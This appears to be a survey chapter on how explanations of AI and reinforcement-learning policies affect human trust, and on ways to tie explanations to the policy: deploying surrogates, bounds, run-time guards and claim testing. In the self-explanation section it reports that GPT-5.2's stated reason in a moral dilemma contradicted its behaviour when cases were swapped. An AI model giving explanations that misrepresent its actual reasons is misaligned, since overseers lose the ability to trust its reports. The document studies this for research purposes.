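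Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in a nutrition app. Thirty participants planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. One group got no explanation. Another read that the recommendation would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The third group read about calories, nutritional values and the app's degree of certainty. Each group had 10 people:

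| Response | No explanation | Empty explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanation clearly increased stated trust and made people feel they understood. Its effect on what they chose is less certain, since a split of 0 out of 10 versus 4 out of 10 would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Choosing the salad was not necessarily a mistake either, because the mother was willing to eat it if the alternatives would make her diet much less effective.

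Eiband and colleagues only simulated the app, so even the informative explanation described calculations that never took place. They recommend that future studies compare explanations with an empty explanation as well as with no explanation. Otherwise researchers may credit the content of an explanation with an effect that any explanation would have had.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

People who say they trust a system more do not necessarily follow it more often. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 participants to guess whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants then saw predictions, supposedly from an AI, that were right only half the time, and could change their answers. Half the participants also read explanations by ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to treat a random line of the lyrics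 as the main reason for each prediction.

Participants who read these explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for those who saw no explanations. But fewer of them ever switched to the AI's answer (7 of 40, compared with 10 of 40). Neither difference was significant, and 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. Having to answer first may also have made participants reluctant to change their minds. Still, none of them remarked that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, even though the system was trained only on the artist's name, country and lyrics.

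Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, found a mismatch in the other direction. Their 286 participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, first alone and then with a classifier's help. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. It highlighted either the words that most influenced its decision, random words or no words. The last column gives the share of opportunities in which participants abandoned a correct label for the classifier's wrong one:

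| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighted words | Average stated trust | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Influential | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Influential | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Influential | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

With the most accurate classifier (97%), people who saw highlights of the words that actually influenced its decisions reported less trust than those who saw no highlighting, but followed its wrong predictions six times as often. So even a faithful explanation can increase overreliance. This result needs replication, because each participant saw only about one mistake by this classifier and each group had roughly 32 people. Papenmeier and colleagues also describe their measure of reliance as ambiguous and highly variable.

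They also conclude that explanations cannot trick people into trusting a bad classifier, since trust in the 3% classifier was low in all three groups. That is true when people can see the classifier's mistakes, and these participants could read each tweet and notice that nearly every label was wrong. A carer who watches the robot in a well-lit corridor sees no mistakes and has little besides the explanation to go by.

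An explanation that makes little sense to people can also cause too much distrust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with an image classifier in which such explanations made participants underestimate the system's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. People may therefore be less willing to approve a good policy if a faithful explanation shows that it works in ways they find strange, so designers have a reason to prefer plausible explanations even if they don't intend to deceive.

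### Rationales learned from human players

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, aimed to produce explanations that sound like a person's. They had 60 people play *Frogger*, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river on floating logs, and explain each move aloud. A neural network learned from over 2,000 of these explanations to write a *rationale* for any move in any situation. One version of the network received only the seven-by-seven square area around the frog, and the other received the whole board.

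In the first study, 128 participants watched videos of five moves and rated three rationales for each. The ratings measured liking (for example, whether a rationale justified the move) and trust (confidence in the character's ability). The network's rationales scored far higher than explanations picked at random from the human players, but lower than the best human ones. In the second study, 65 participants compared the two versions of the network. The whole-board version gave 48 of them more confidence in the agent, while the other version did so for 15. Participants thought the whole-board rationales showed more awareness and long-term planning.

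That impression came from the network that wrote the rationales. Ehsan and colleagues had found that a trained agent could play the game well with a limited view of the board. People who read whole-board rationales for such an agent may well conclude that it plans for dangers it cannot see. The moves in the videos came from human players rather than a trained agent, so the studies show which explanations inspire confidence, but not whether any policy deserved it. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that rationales need not reveal how an agent decides, and suggest adding other explanations where people need more technical detail.

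### Checking rules that are exactly right

People can also be too confident when a description contains no errors. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for rules about behaviour over time, such as "reach the flag within 20 steps and always stay two squares away from opponents". They gave 62 people rules that defined exactly which plans a team could choose in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether every permitted plan would win, some permitted plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy the rules.

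Each participant judged 30 sets of rules, presented as formulas, English text or decision trees. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the sets were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. People preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. An inspector may therefore misjudge a tree distilled from a policy network even if the tree matches the network perfectly.

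Participants' mistakes tended to be reassuring. They usually recognised valid rules but usually failed to notice when rules allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Participants were barely more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 who knew formal methods did somewhat better than the others, but they were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong.

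Practice may not solve this quickly. In *STL*, a follow-up with the same main title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had 55 people judge rules for a similar game as either valid or invalid. Some had to draw three permitted, winning paths before answering "valid", or one permitted, losing path before answering "invalid", and one group of these people also received feedback on whether their paths obeyed the rules. Accuracy was 62% for people who drew no paths, 66% for those who drew paths without feedback and 67% for those who drew paths with feedback. These differences were not significant, and random guessing would have scored 50%.

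This time the participants were not significantly worse at judging invalid rules, so the bias towards approval may depend on how researchers set the task. But when people wrongly approved invalid rules, they had often drawn paths that obeyed those rules. Even if three permitted paths win, another may lose. One participant instead imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, which is a better way to look for a dangerous exception.

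These experiments measured whether people could work out the consequences of rules, which is a demanding form of prediction. The participants had little training and the setting was a game, so the exact percentages may not apply to professional inspectors. Even so, inspectors who feel certain after reading a surrogate tree should not treat that feeling as evidence.

### Recent studies of trained agents

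Some recent studies of explanations for reinforcement learning agents measure only liking and trust. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports high average ratings, between 4.00 and 4.75, for six statements about its explanations and the agents. Participants gave the highest rating to the statement that the explanations were consistent with the agents' strategies. They had seen some of the actual outcomes, but outcomes cannot confirm the agents' reasons. Qian and colleagues showed people pairs of game clips, one played by the network and one by a surrogate, and asked how much they trusted the players. This tests the surrogate as a player, not as an explanation of the network.

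*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) studied texts in which a language model describes the graphics that other explanation methods produce. With these texts, people felt they understood the AI better and said they trusted it more. The statistical analysis suggests that trust rose partly because people felt they understood more. But that feeling can be mistaken, since people who read an empty explanation in the nutrition app had it too.

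Boggess and colleagues measured how well people could predict agents' behavior from an explanation, as well as how much they liked the explanation. Participants saw a map of a search-and-rescue mission with four agents and four tasks, read an explanation and answered questions about what would happen. They gave better answers and higher ratings with the new explanations than with those from an existing method. Boggess and colleagues think this is because their explanations distinguish what is certain from what is uncertain. The result is good evidence that explanations can help people anticipate what a team of agents will do, though it doesn't show when people would leave a decision to the agents.

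*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) comes closer to measuring reliance. Participants gave an agent feedback, which changed its policy, and later chose whether to delegate a task to the agent or do it themselves. To explain the change, the researchers showed some participants the agent's behaviour on the same board where they had given the feedback. Others saw its behaviour on boards chosen to show a salient contrast, or on random boards.

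Average satisfaction was similar in all three groups, at 4.98, 4.90 and 4.61 respectively. People who saw the original board were most likely to say that the explanations showed how their feedback had changed the agent. But the salient-contrast group delegated most often, and it was the only group in which the people who delegated had significantly better agents than those who didn't. Their trust was therefore better matched to the quality of their agents, a difference that the satisfaction ratings would not have shown.

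### When explanations reduce overreliance

Explanations can also make people less likely to accept an AI's mistake. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, acknowledge that earlier experiments mostly found no such benefit, or even found that explanations increased overreliance. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, so people have no reason to check an explanation when that takes as much effort as the task itself.

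In five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

The highlighted route made no notable difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, because following a highlighted line is much easier than solving a maze that large alone. The other studies supported this account, as overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn more money for correct answers.

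This is strong evidence against the view that explanations inevitably make people careless. But the result depends on an unusual property of the explanations. A route through a maze itself proves that the exit is right, and anyone can check it against the walls without knowing how the AI found it. Participants had also learned during training that the AI made mistakes, which gave them a reason to check.

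An explanation of a robot's plan can also help people spot a fault. If the robot displays its intended route on a floor plan, a carer can see that it runs through a locked door. An explanation such as "I waited because somebody was in the corridor" may be easy to read, but it lacks the information that would expose the fault.

### A design that would isolate false reassurance

To measure false reassurance directly, researchers would have to vary the faithfulness of the explanation and the soundness of the policy independently. In the care home, they could use one policy that waits for people and another that waits for the corridor light. Both behave identically as long as the bulb works. Each participant would watch one of the robots in ordinary conditions, read one explanation and decide whether to approve the robot for unsupervised work:

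| Explanation | Sound policy, responds to people | Faulty policy, responds to the light |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "I waited because somebody was there" | "I waited because the light was on" |
| Unfaithful | "I waited because the light was on" | "I waited because somebody was there" |

Let A be the share of participants who approve the robot. The effect of the unfaithful explanation on approval of the faulty policy is

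$$A(\text{unfaithful, faulty}) - A(\text{faithful, faulty})$$

The bail study measured roughly this difference, by comparing the misleading explanations with the model's own rules. But without the sound policy, researchers can't tell whether a faithful explanation helps people make distinctions or merely makes them suspicious of everything. They also need participants who see no explanation. Two invented sets of approval rates show why:

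| Group | If people judge by content | If any explanation reassures |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% |
| Faithful, sound policy | 90% | 80% |
| Faithful, faulty policy | 20% | 80% |
| Unfaithful, sound policy | 20% | 80% |
| Unfaithful, faulty policy | 90% | 80% |

In the middle column, the difference is 70 percentage points, and more faithful explanations would solve the problem. In the last column, the difference is zero, but an additional 30% of participants approve the faulty robot when they see an explanation of either kind. More faithful explanations would not help in that case, because people aren't using the content. The bail study resembles the middle column and the nutrition app resembles the last, so it matters which column describes people who assess robots. Adding a group that sees an empty explanation would help separate the two effects.

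Papenmeier and colleagues came closest to this design, since they varied both accuracy and faithfulness. But their unfaithful explanations were random words, which few people would find convincing, and participants could see the classifiers' mistakes. They call for tests of explanations that look meaningful but are unfaithful. In the new experiment, the faithful and unfaithful explanations should match in length, style and fluency, and participants should not be able to see the fault before they decide.

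Approval is only a stated intention, so participants should then supervise the robot in a simulator where the bulb sometimes fails while somebody is in the corridor. Researchers could measure how much participants rely on the robot by whether they stop it in time, and ask for predictions just beforehand to see whether participants foresaw the danger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 20% and 40%, researchers would need about 80 people in each group, compared with about 10 in the bail study.

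## Tying the explanation back to the policy

Better experiments would show how much false reassurance explanations cause, but engineers can also reduce the danger by tying the explanation more closely to the policy. They can let the surrogate choose the robot's actions, calculate a limit on how far the robot's real behaviour can differ from the behaviour they verified, install a verified program that overrides dangerous actions, or run the network to test each claim in the explanation before users read it.

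### Letting the surrogate take control

A robot that runs the tree instead of the network acts on the same rules that its explanations describe. If the tree tests for a person, the display can truthfully read "I waited because somebody was in the corridor", and the robot will still wait when the bulb fails.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use readable models from the start whenever a decision seriously affects people's lives. An explanation that reproduced everything the original model computes would be the same as that model, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and users who can't tell which tenth have no reason to trust any of them. The conversion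 by Chang and colleagues is an exception, because it produces a tree that matches its network on every input. This hardly weakens Rudin's conclusion, since such a tree could replace the network.

Rudin's example of an unfaithful surrogate is a model of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. An unfaithful surrogate can therefore cause false alarm as well as false reassurance. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

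Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, readable models often perform no worse than others when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Understanding the results helped much more, because it let the team correct mistakes in the data. COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs but is no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes.

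These examples involve single predictions from tables of data, whereas a robot has to make a long series of decisions. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled existing networks for this kind of task into about 40,000 small policies, including linear formulas, decision trees and tiny neural networks. On simple control tasks, the small policies almost always matched the original networks. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, although some fairly simple ones could play Pong or make a two-legged robot run. None reached the target score in *Seaquest*, where the state has 180 features.

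This is less favourable than the 2024 results of Kohler and colleagues, whose editable tree programs matched their networks, possibly because the trees in the 2025 study had at most 128 nodes. A larger tree might succeed in *Seaquest* where these failed, but it would be harder to read.

To compare how readable the policies were, Kohler and colleagues rewrote each one as a plain list of instructions. They used the time a computer took to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. Trees did well on time, because each decision follows only one path through the tree, but a small neural network could do better than a tree on size. That one path is enough to show a carer why the robot has just stopped, but an inspector checking whether it ever drives towards people may need to read the whole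 tree.

Large trees are often the price of accuracy. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, converts networks into ordered lists of rules that a computer can run, and proves how fast such lists can grow. Suppose each rule compares individual features with thresholds, and there are B thresholds per feature. As B increases, the disagreement with the network shrinks at least in proportion to 1/B. But if the boundary between two of the network's actions runs diagonally across d features, the number of rules grows at least in proportion to

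$$B^{\,d-1}$$

Cutting the disagreement to a tenth by using ten times as many thresholds therefore takes about 1,000 times as many rules in cart-pole, which has four features, and about 10 million times as many in LunarLander, which has eight.

A better vocabulary can avoid this growth. Garrido-Merchán trained a network to fetch a key and open a door on an 8-by-8 grid, then distilled it into nine rules about the relations between objects. The same rules worked on 6-by-6 and 16-by-16 grids, with average scores of 0.95 and 0.99. Decision trees that tested exact coordinates did equally well on the original grid but scored zero on the others. In cart-pole, which has no such relations, the rule list earned less than ordinary trees in all 15 repetitions.

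Deploying the surrogate restores three of the guarantees of an explicit agent model. Every statement can be true of the rules that choose the actions, further facts cannot change which rule chose an action, and an inspector can look up each rule. Proofs like those for VIPER's trees then also apply to the robot itself. Deployment usually does not restore the comparison with foils, because a tree can follow its rules perfectly and still choose badly. Garrido-Merchán restored this comparison too on a two-room task with 16,944 possible states, using a program that edited the rules and kept only changes that increased the exactly calculated reward. The program reached the best possible total in every repetition, but few robots operate in surroundings small enough for that calculation.

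### Bounding the gap between model and environment

Proofs about a deployed tree still need an accurate model of the surroundings, and nobody has a complete set of equations for a care home. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, learn a simplified model from experience and calculate how wrong it can be. Their method has four steps:

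1. Run the original network and record what happens.
2. Train an encoder that assigns each state one of a limited number of codes, a model that predicts the next code and the reward, and a distilled policy that chooses actions from the codes.
3. Run the distilled policy in the real environment and measure the errors in the model's predictions.
4. Verify the distilled policy in the simplified model, and use the measured errors to limit how far the result can be from the truth.

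Let p(s, a) be the probability of an eventual failure in the real environment after the distilled policy takes action a in state s, and let p̄(s, a) be the corresponding probability in the simplified model. Both give less weight to later failures, multiplying each by γᵗ if it happens after t steps. The transition loss L_P is the average distance between the model's predictions of the next code and the true probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

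$$\mathbb{E}\,|p(s,a) - \bar{p}(s,a)| \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L_P$$

where the average covers the states and actions that occur when the distilled policy is in control.

The result assumes that the environment keeps returning to the same kinds of situation, as it does in tasks that restart after each run, and that rewards lie within known limits. It also assumes that each code preserves the facts the engineers want to verify, so a state with a collision can't share a code with a safe one.

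The loss is an average over real experience, so engineers have to estimate it. To be 99.5% sure that an estimate is within 0.01 of the true value, they need about 33,400 steps. A robot that acts once a second would collect these in just over nine hours. But the estimate applies only to surroundings like those where the robot collected the data, so engineers would need new measurements if the robot moved to another building.

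The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the transition loss is 99. Delgrange and colleagues mostly measured losses between 0.2 and 0.6, so the bound on the difference between the two probabilities is about 20 to 59. Since probabilities can't differ by more than 1, this gives no information. Bringing the bound down to 0.05 would require a transition loss of about 0.0005.

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) describes an improved method with the same problem. For cart-pole, a model with 512 codes gave a failure probability of 0.03, but the estimated transition loss was 0.40. The bound is therefore about 40, so the true failure probability could be anything from 0 to 1. In LunarLander the loss was only 0.13, but the bound is still 13.

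The bounds are loose partly because the researchers estimate the loss as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the code that actually came next. If two codes are equally likely and the model correctly gives each a probability of 0.5, the estimate is 0.5, although the true loss is zero. The models may therefore be considerably better than the bounds suggest. The 2023 study also compared the distilled policies' total reward in the environment and in the model, and found a difference of 0.04 for LunarLander and 3.7 for cart-pole. These comparisons are useful tests, but they don't guarantee anything about the failure probability.

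Much tighter bounds are possible when engineers can list every state. Garrido-Merchán starts from a worst-case bound on the reward lost by replacing the network π with a surrogate π̂. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the two disagree in a share ε of states, this bound is

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} = 20{,}000\,\varepsilon \quad\text{for } \gamma = 0.99$$

Total reward lies between −100 and 100 in this case, so the bound becomes useless once the disagreement reaches 1%. It treats every disagreement as a disaster. The exact loss depends on what each disagreement costs:

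$$J(\pi) - J(\hat{\pi}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s:\,\hat{\pi}(s)\ne\pi(s)} d(s)\,A(s)$$

Here J is the expected total reward, and d(s) is the share of time the network spends in state s, with more weight on early steps. A(s) is the reward the surrogate would gain by taking the network's action once in s and then returning to its own rules. On the two-room task, a certificate based on this formula was typically about 13,700 times tighter than the worst-case bound. However, engineers who can calculate this certificate can also calculate the network's own reward exactly, without a surrogate.

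The bounds by Delgrange and colleagues do not apply to the original network. The network chooses actions from the full state, but the simplified model supplies only codes, so a verifier working in the model can't determine what the network would do. The guarantee holds only if the distilled policy controls the robot. In the experiments, the distilled policy eventually earned about as much reward as the network, so using it need not reduce performance much. *Deep SPI* (2025) proves a related bound from data that another policy collected, provided that the new policy stays close to that one.

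In principle, this approach restores the link between a verified statement and the real environment, within a stated error. It does not restore the comparison with foils, because the average covers only actions that the distilled policy takes. It is also a poor source of explanations for carers, because the codes are strings of 9 to 16 binary digits. A decoder can produce a typical state for each code, but the network that assigns the codes is opaque.

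### A verified program as a guard

If the network performs much better than any verified program, engineers can keep it in control and use the program only in emergencies. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, call this arrangement a shield. They search for a simple program that imitates the network and for a region of states with three properties:

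- It contains every permitted starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- If the program acts in any state in the region, the next state is also in the region.

Together, these properties prove that the program never reaches an unsafe state. If the search covers only some of the starting states, it uses an uncovered one to build another program with its own region, and repeats this until the regions cover every starting state.

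While the robot is running, the guard predicts the state that would follow the network's next action. If that state is in the safe region, the robot takes that action; otherwise, it takes the program's action. Either way the robot stays in the region, so the combined system is safe even though nobody has verified the network.

Zhu and colleagues tested guards on 15 simulated control tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven tasks the network never failed. In the other eight it failed between 8 and 371 times without a guard, and the guards prevented every failure:

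| Task | Failures without guard | Interventions by guard | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% |
| Eight-car convoy | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

A guard may intervene many times in one run, because the network can output another unsafe action immediately after a correction. In the oscillator task, 74% of interventions prevented an unsafe action, and the rest were unnecessary because the actions they replaced would have been harmless.

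Keeping the network was worthwhile because the guarded network reached a steady state faster than the program alone. In cart-pole, it took 681 steps on average, while the program took 1,913. For the self-driving car, the averages were 146 and 514.

The main requirement is a model of how the system moves, because both the proof and the prediction of the next state depend on it. The model can allow for limited disturbances, such as a bend in the road, but a guard with the wrong model may let a dangerous action through. If the system changes, engineers need a new guard, though not necessarily a new network. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole in cart-pole by 15 centimetres, they built a new guard in four minutes, whereas training a network of that size took at least 25 minutes. The old network failed in 3 of 1,000 runs with the longer pole, and the new guard prevented these failures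 by intervening eight times.

In the care home, a guard could stop the robot whenever the network's next action would bring it too close to a person. If the corridor bulb failed and the network commanded the robot to drive on, the guard would still stop the robot before it got too close to anyone, provided that the guard's sensors could detect people in the dark. This would keep the residents safe even if nobody had discovered that the network depends on the light.

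This protection is valuable, but it does not explain the network. Zhu and colleagues warn that the proof about their program does not carry over to the network, which may behave in ways the program does not capture. Yet they suggest that the program can help people interpret the network. For a simple pendulum, the program multiplies the angle by −12.05 and the angular speed by −5.87, then adds the results, so it pushes against the pendulum's lean and motion. The network plausibly does the same, but the warning about the proof applies equally to this interpretation. For the stricter pendulum task in the table, the program has three branches and chooses between them using polynomial conditions with 13 terms each.

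A guard provides faithful explanations of its own interventions. "The guard stopped the robot because the next move would have brought it within a metre of a person" can be exactly true, and an inspector can check it against the guard's program. A record of interventions also helps engineers find faults, because a cluster of them in dark corridors would suggest that poor lighting is the cause. Carers who can't see that record may notice only that the robot always stops for people, and conclude that the network recognises people. If a later version of the robot then leaves out the guard to save computing time, the danger that the guard prevented will return.

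### Testing each claim on the policy

None of these methods shows why the original network acts as it does. To find out, engineers have to change its inputs and observe what it does. In the corridor example, a single test can refute the claim that the robot waits for people, which no number of ordinary recordings could do. Engineers remove the person from the recorded state, leave the light on and run the network. It still waits, so the person's presence wasn't necessary for its decision.

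Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, automate tests of this kind with a system called FAX. A language model first drafts an explanation, using standard tools such as scores for the importance of each feature. FAX then checks the draft:

1. It splits the draft into separate claims about the policy.
2. It picks out claims that rest on unreliable tools or on the language model's general knowledge.
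3. For each of these, it plans up to three tests, preferably changes to the state for which the claim predicts a particular result.
4. It runs the policy on the changed states and marks each claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
5. It writes the final explanation, keeping corroborated claims and removing or rewriting refuted ones. It leaves out inconclusive claims or presents them as uncertain.

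Kim and colleagues tested FAX on Crafter, a game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and meets monsters. They trained three policies with different rewards, one for finding diamonds, one for collecting as many items as possible and one with a penalty for attacking monsters. General knowledge of the game is little help in telling these policies apart, since they may take the same action in the same state for different reasons. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a state and a question, such as why the agent makes a pickaxe instead of a sword:

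| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Dashboard that displays the tools' results | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model with tools but no tests | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, with general reflection on the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The explanations written without tests were fluent and relevant, so readers would have had little reason to doubt them. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft, a method called reflection, made almost no difference. On identical drafts, FAX scored 0.22 higher than reflection and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. This suggests that the improvement came from running the policy rather than from a second round of writing. But the study did not give the other methods the same number of extra queries to the policy, so some of the benefit may come from having more information of any kind.

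The faithfulness score measures how often predictions based on an explanation are correct. Another language model uses the explanation to write five predictions, each stating how to change the state and which action the policy will then take. The researchers run the policy on the changed states and count the correct predictions. Even with FAX, the score was 0.46, so more than half of the predictions were wrong. The score was 0.54 for questions about why the agent acted, but only 0.35 for questions about what would change its action.

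The score doesn't measure the share of true statements in an explanation, because the evaluating model can draw a wrong conclusion from a true statement or make a correct prediction from a false one. For example, the evaluator might use the explanation "the robot waited because somebody was in the corridor" to predict that the robot will drive on if the corridor is empty and the light is off. The prediction is correct, but the explanation is false because the robot is responding to the light.

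Scores for different methods are also not perfectly comparable, because the tests depend on the explanation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that describes a few simple, already tested reactions may lead to easier predictions than one that describes a general strategy. FAX has an advantage here because its explanations can include the results of its own edits, and the evaluator uses the same editing tool. The researchers did not test whether the explanations help people make better predictions.

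Their experiments on familiar tables of data show that the choice of benchmark matters, because a plausible guess can look faithful when the model behaves as people expect. The task was to predict whether a change in a person's data would raise or lower a model's score, so random guessing would be right half the time. The language model without tools scored 0.74, higher than FAX's 0.70, because its general knowledge of diabetes, credit and crime helped it predict how models trained on such data would behave. The researchers then removed the most important feature from each model and retrained it. The language model's score fell to 0.60 according to the results table, or 0.68 according to the text, while FAX scored 0.71.

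Tests with edited states can also give incomplete or wrong results. FAX examines only the claims in the draft, so it may remove the false claim about the person without discovering that the network responds to the light. If the editing tool also turns off the light when it removes the person, the network will drive on and the test will corroborate the false claim. A test can also refute a claim too quickly. Suppose another network waits if it detects either a person or a light. When both are present, removing only the person changes nothing, although the network would have waited for the person with the light off. To find this out, the tester has to remove each separately and then both together.

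Some edits produce states that would never occur in normal use, so the network's output there may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Other edits are difficult to make. It's easy to change "person present" from yes to no in a list of features, but removing somebody from a camera image may leave shadows or other traces.

Testing restores part of an inspector's ability to detect false statements, even though the network has no written model to consult. FAX used about 38,700 tokens, or pieces of text, per question, compared with 14,900 for the same system without tests. That increase seems modest for an inspection, but FAX may be too slow for a robot that has to explain itself while somebody is waiting. Kim and colleagues warn that a "verified" explanation is not necessarily correct everywhere, and that people may reduce their oversight if they assume it is.

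### Explanations from the model itself

A language model can also explain its own decisions, without a surrogate. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. Five language models, several of which were also among the 18, then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects including health, business and ethics.

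If A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ the share with it, the normalised gain is

$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% has a gain of 30%, because it corrects 6 of the 20 errors per 100 predictions. Every model's explanations improved predictions, with gains between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outside observers lack.

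This is encouraging for systems that use language models to make decisions, but a network that only outputs "wait" or "drive forward" can't describe its reasons. Some self-explanations were also seriously misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men instead of steering it into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered the car into the men.

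Mayne and colleagues took the similar cases from real data and allowed them to differ in at most two features. This avoids the unrealistic states that edits can produce, but it can't separate features that always occur together in the data, such as the person and the light in the care-home corridor. An inspector would still need edits to do that.

### What each method restores

The table compares the methods with the guarantees that an explicit agent model provides. It also includes the safety proofs that an ordinary surrogate cannot transfer to a network. It omits self-explanations because they are another source of claims to test.

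| Guarantee | Deploying the surrogate | Bounding the gap | Run-time guard | Testing claims on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements are true of whatever chooses the actions | Yes | Yes, if the distilled policy is in control | Only for the guard's interventions | Only as far as the tests reach |
| The chosen action is no worse than any foil | Only if engineers prove that the policy is optimal | No | No, only that it is safe | No |
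| Further facts cannot overturn the explanation | Yes, for the rule that chose the action | Yes, for the code that determined the action | Only for the guard's interventions | No, another test may refute it |
| An inspector can detect a false statement | Yes, by reading the surrogate | Yes, but the codes are hard to interpret | Only for the guard's interventions | Often, by running the policy |
| A safety proof covers the running system | Yes, if the model of the environment is right | Within a margin of error that is usually too wide | Yes, if the model of the environment is right | No |
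| Main cost | Lower performance or a surrogate too large to read | Data from the real environment and control by the distilled policy | A model of how the system moves, and computing time | Editable states and many runs of the policy |
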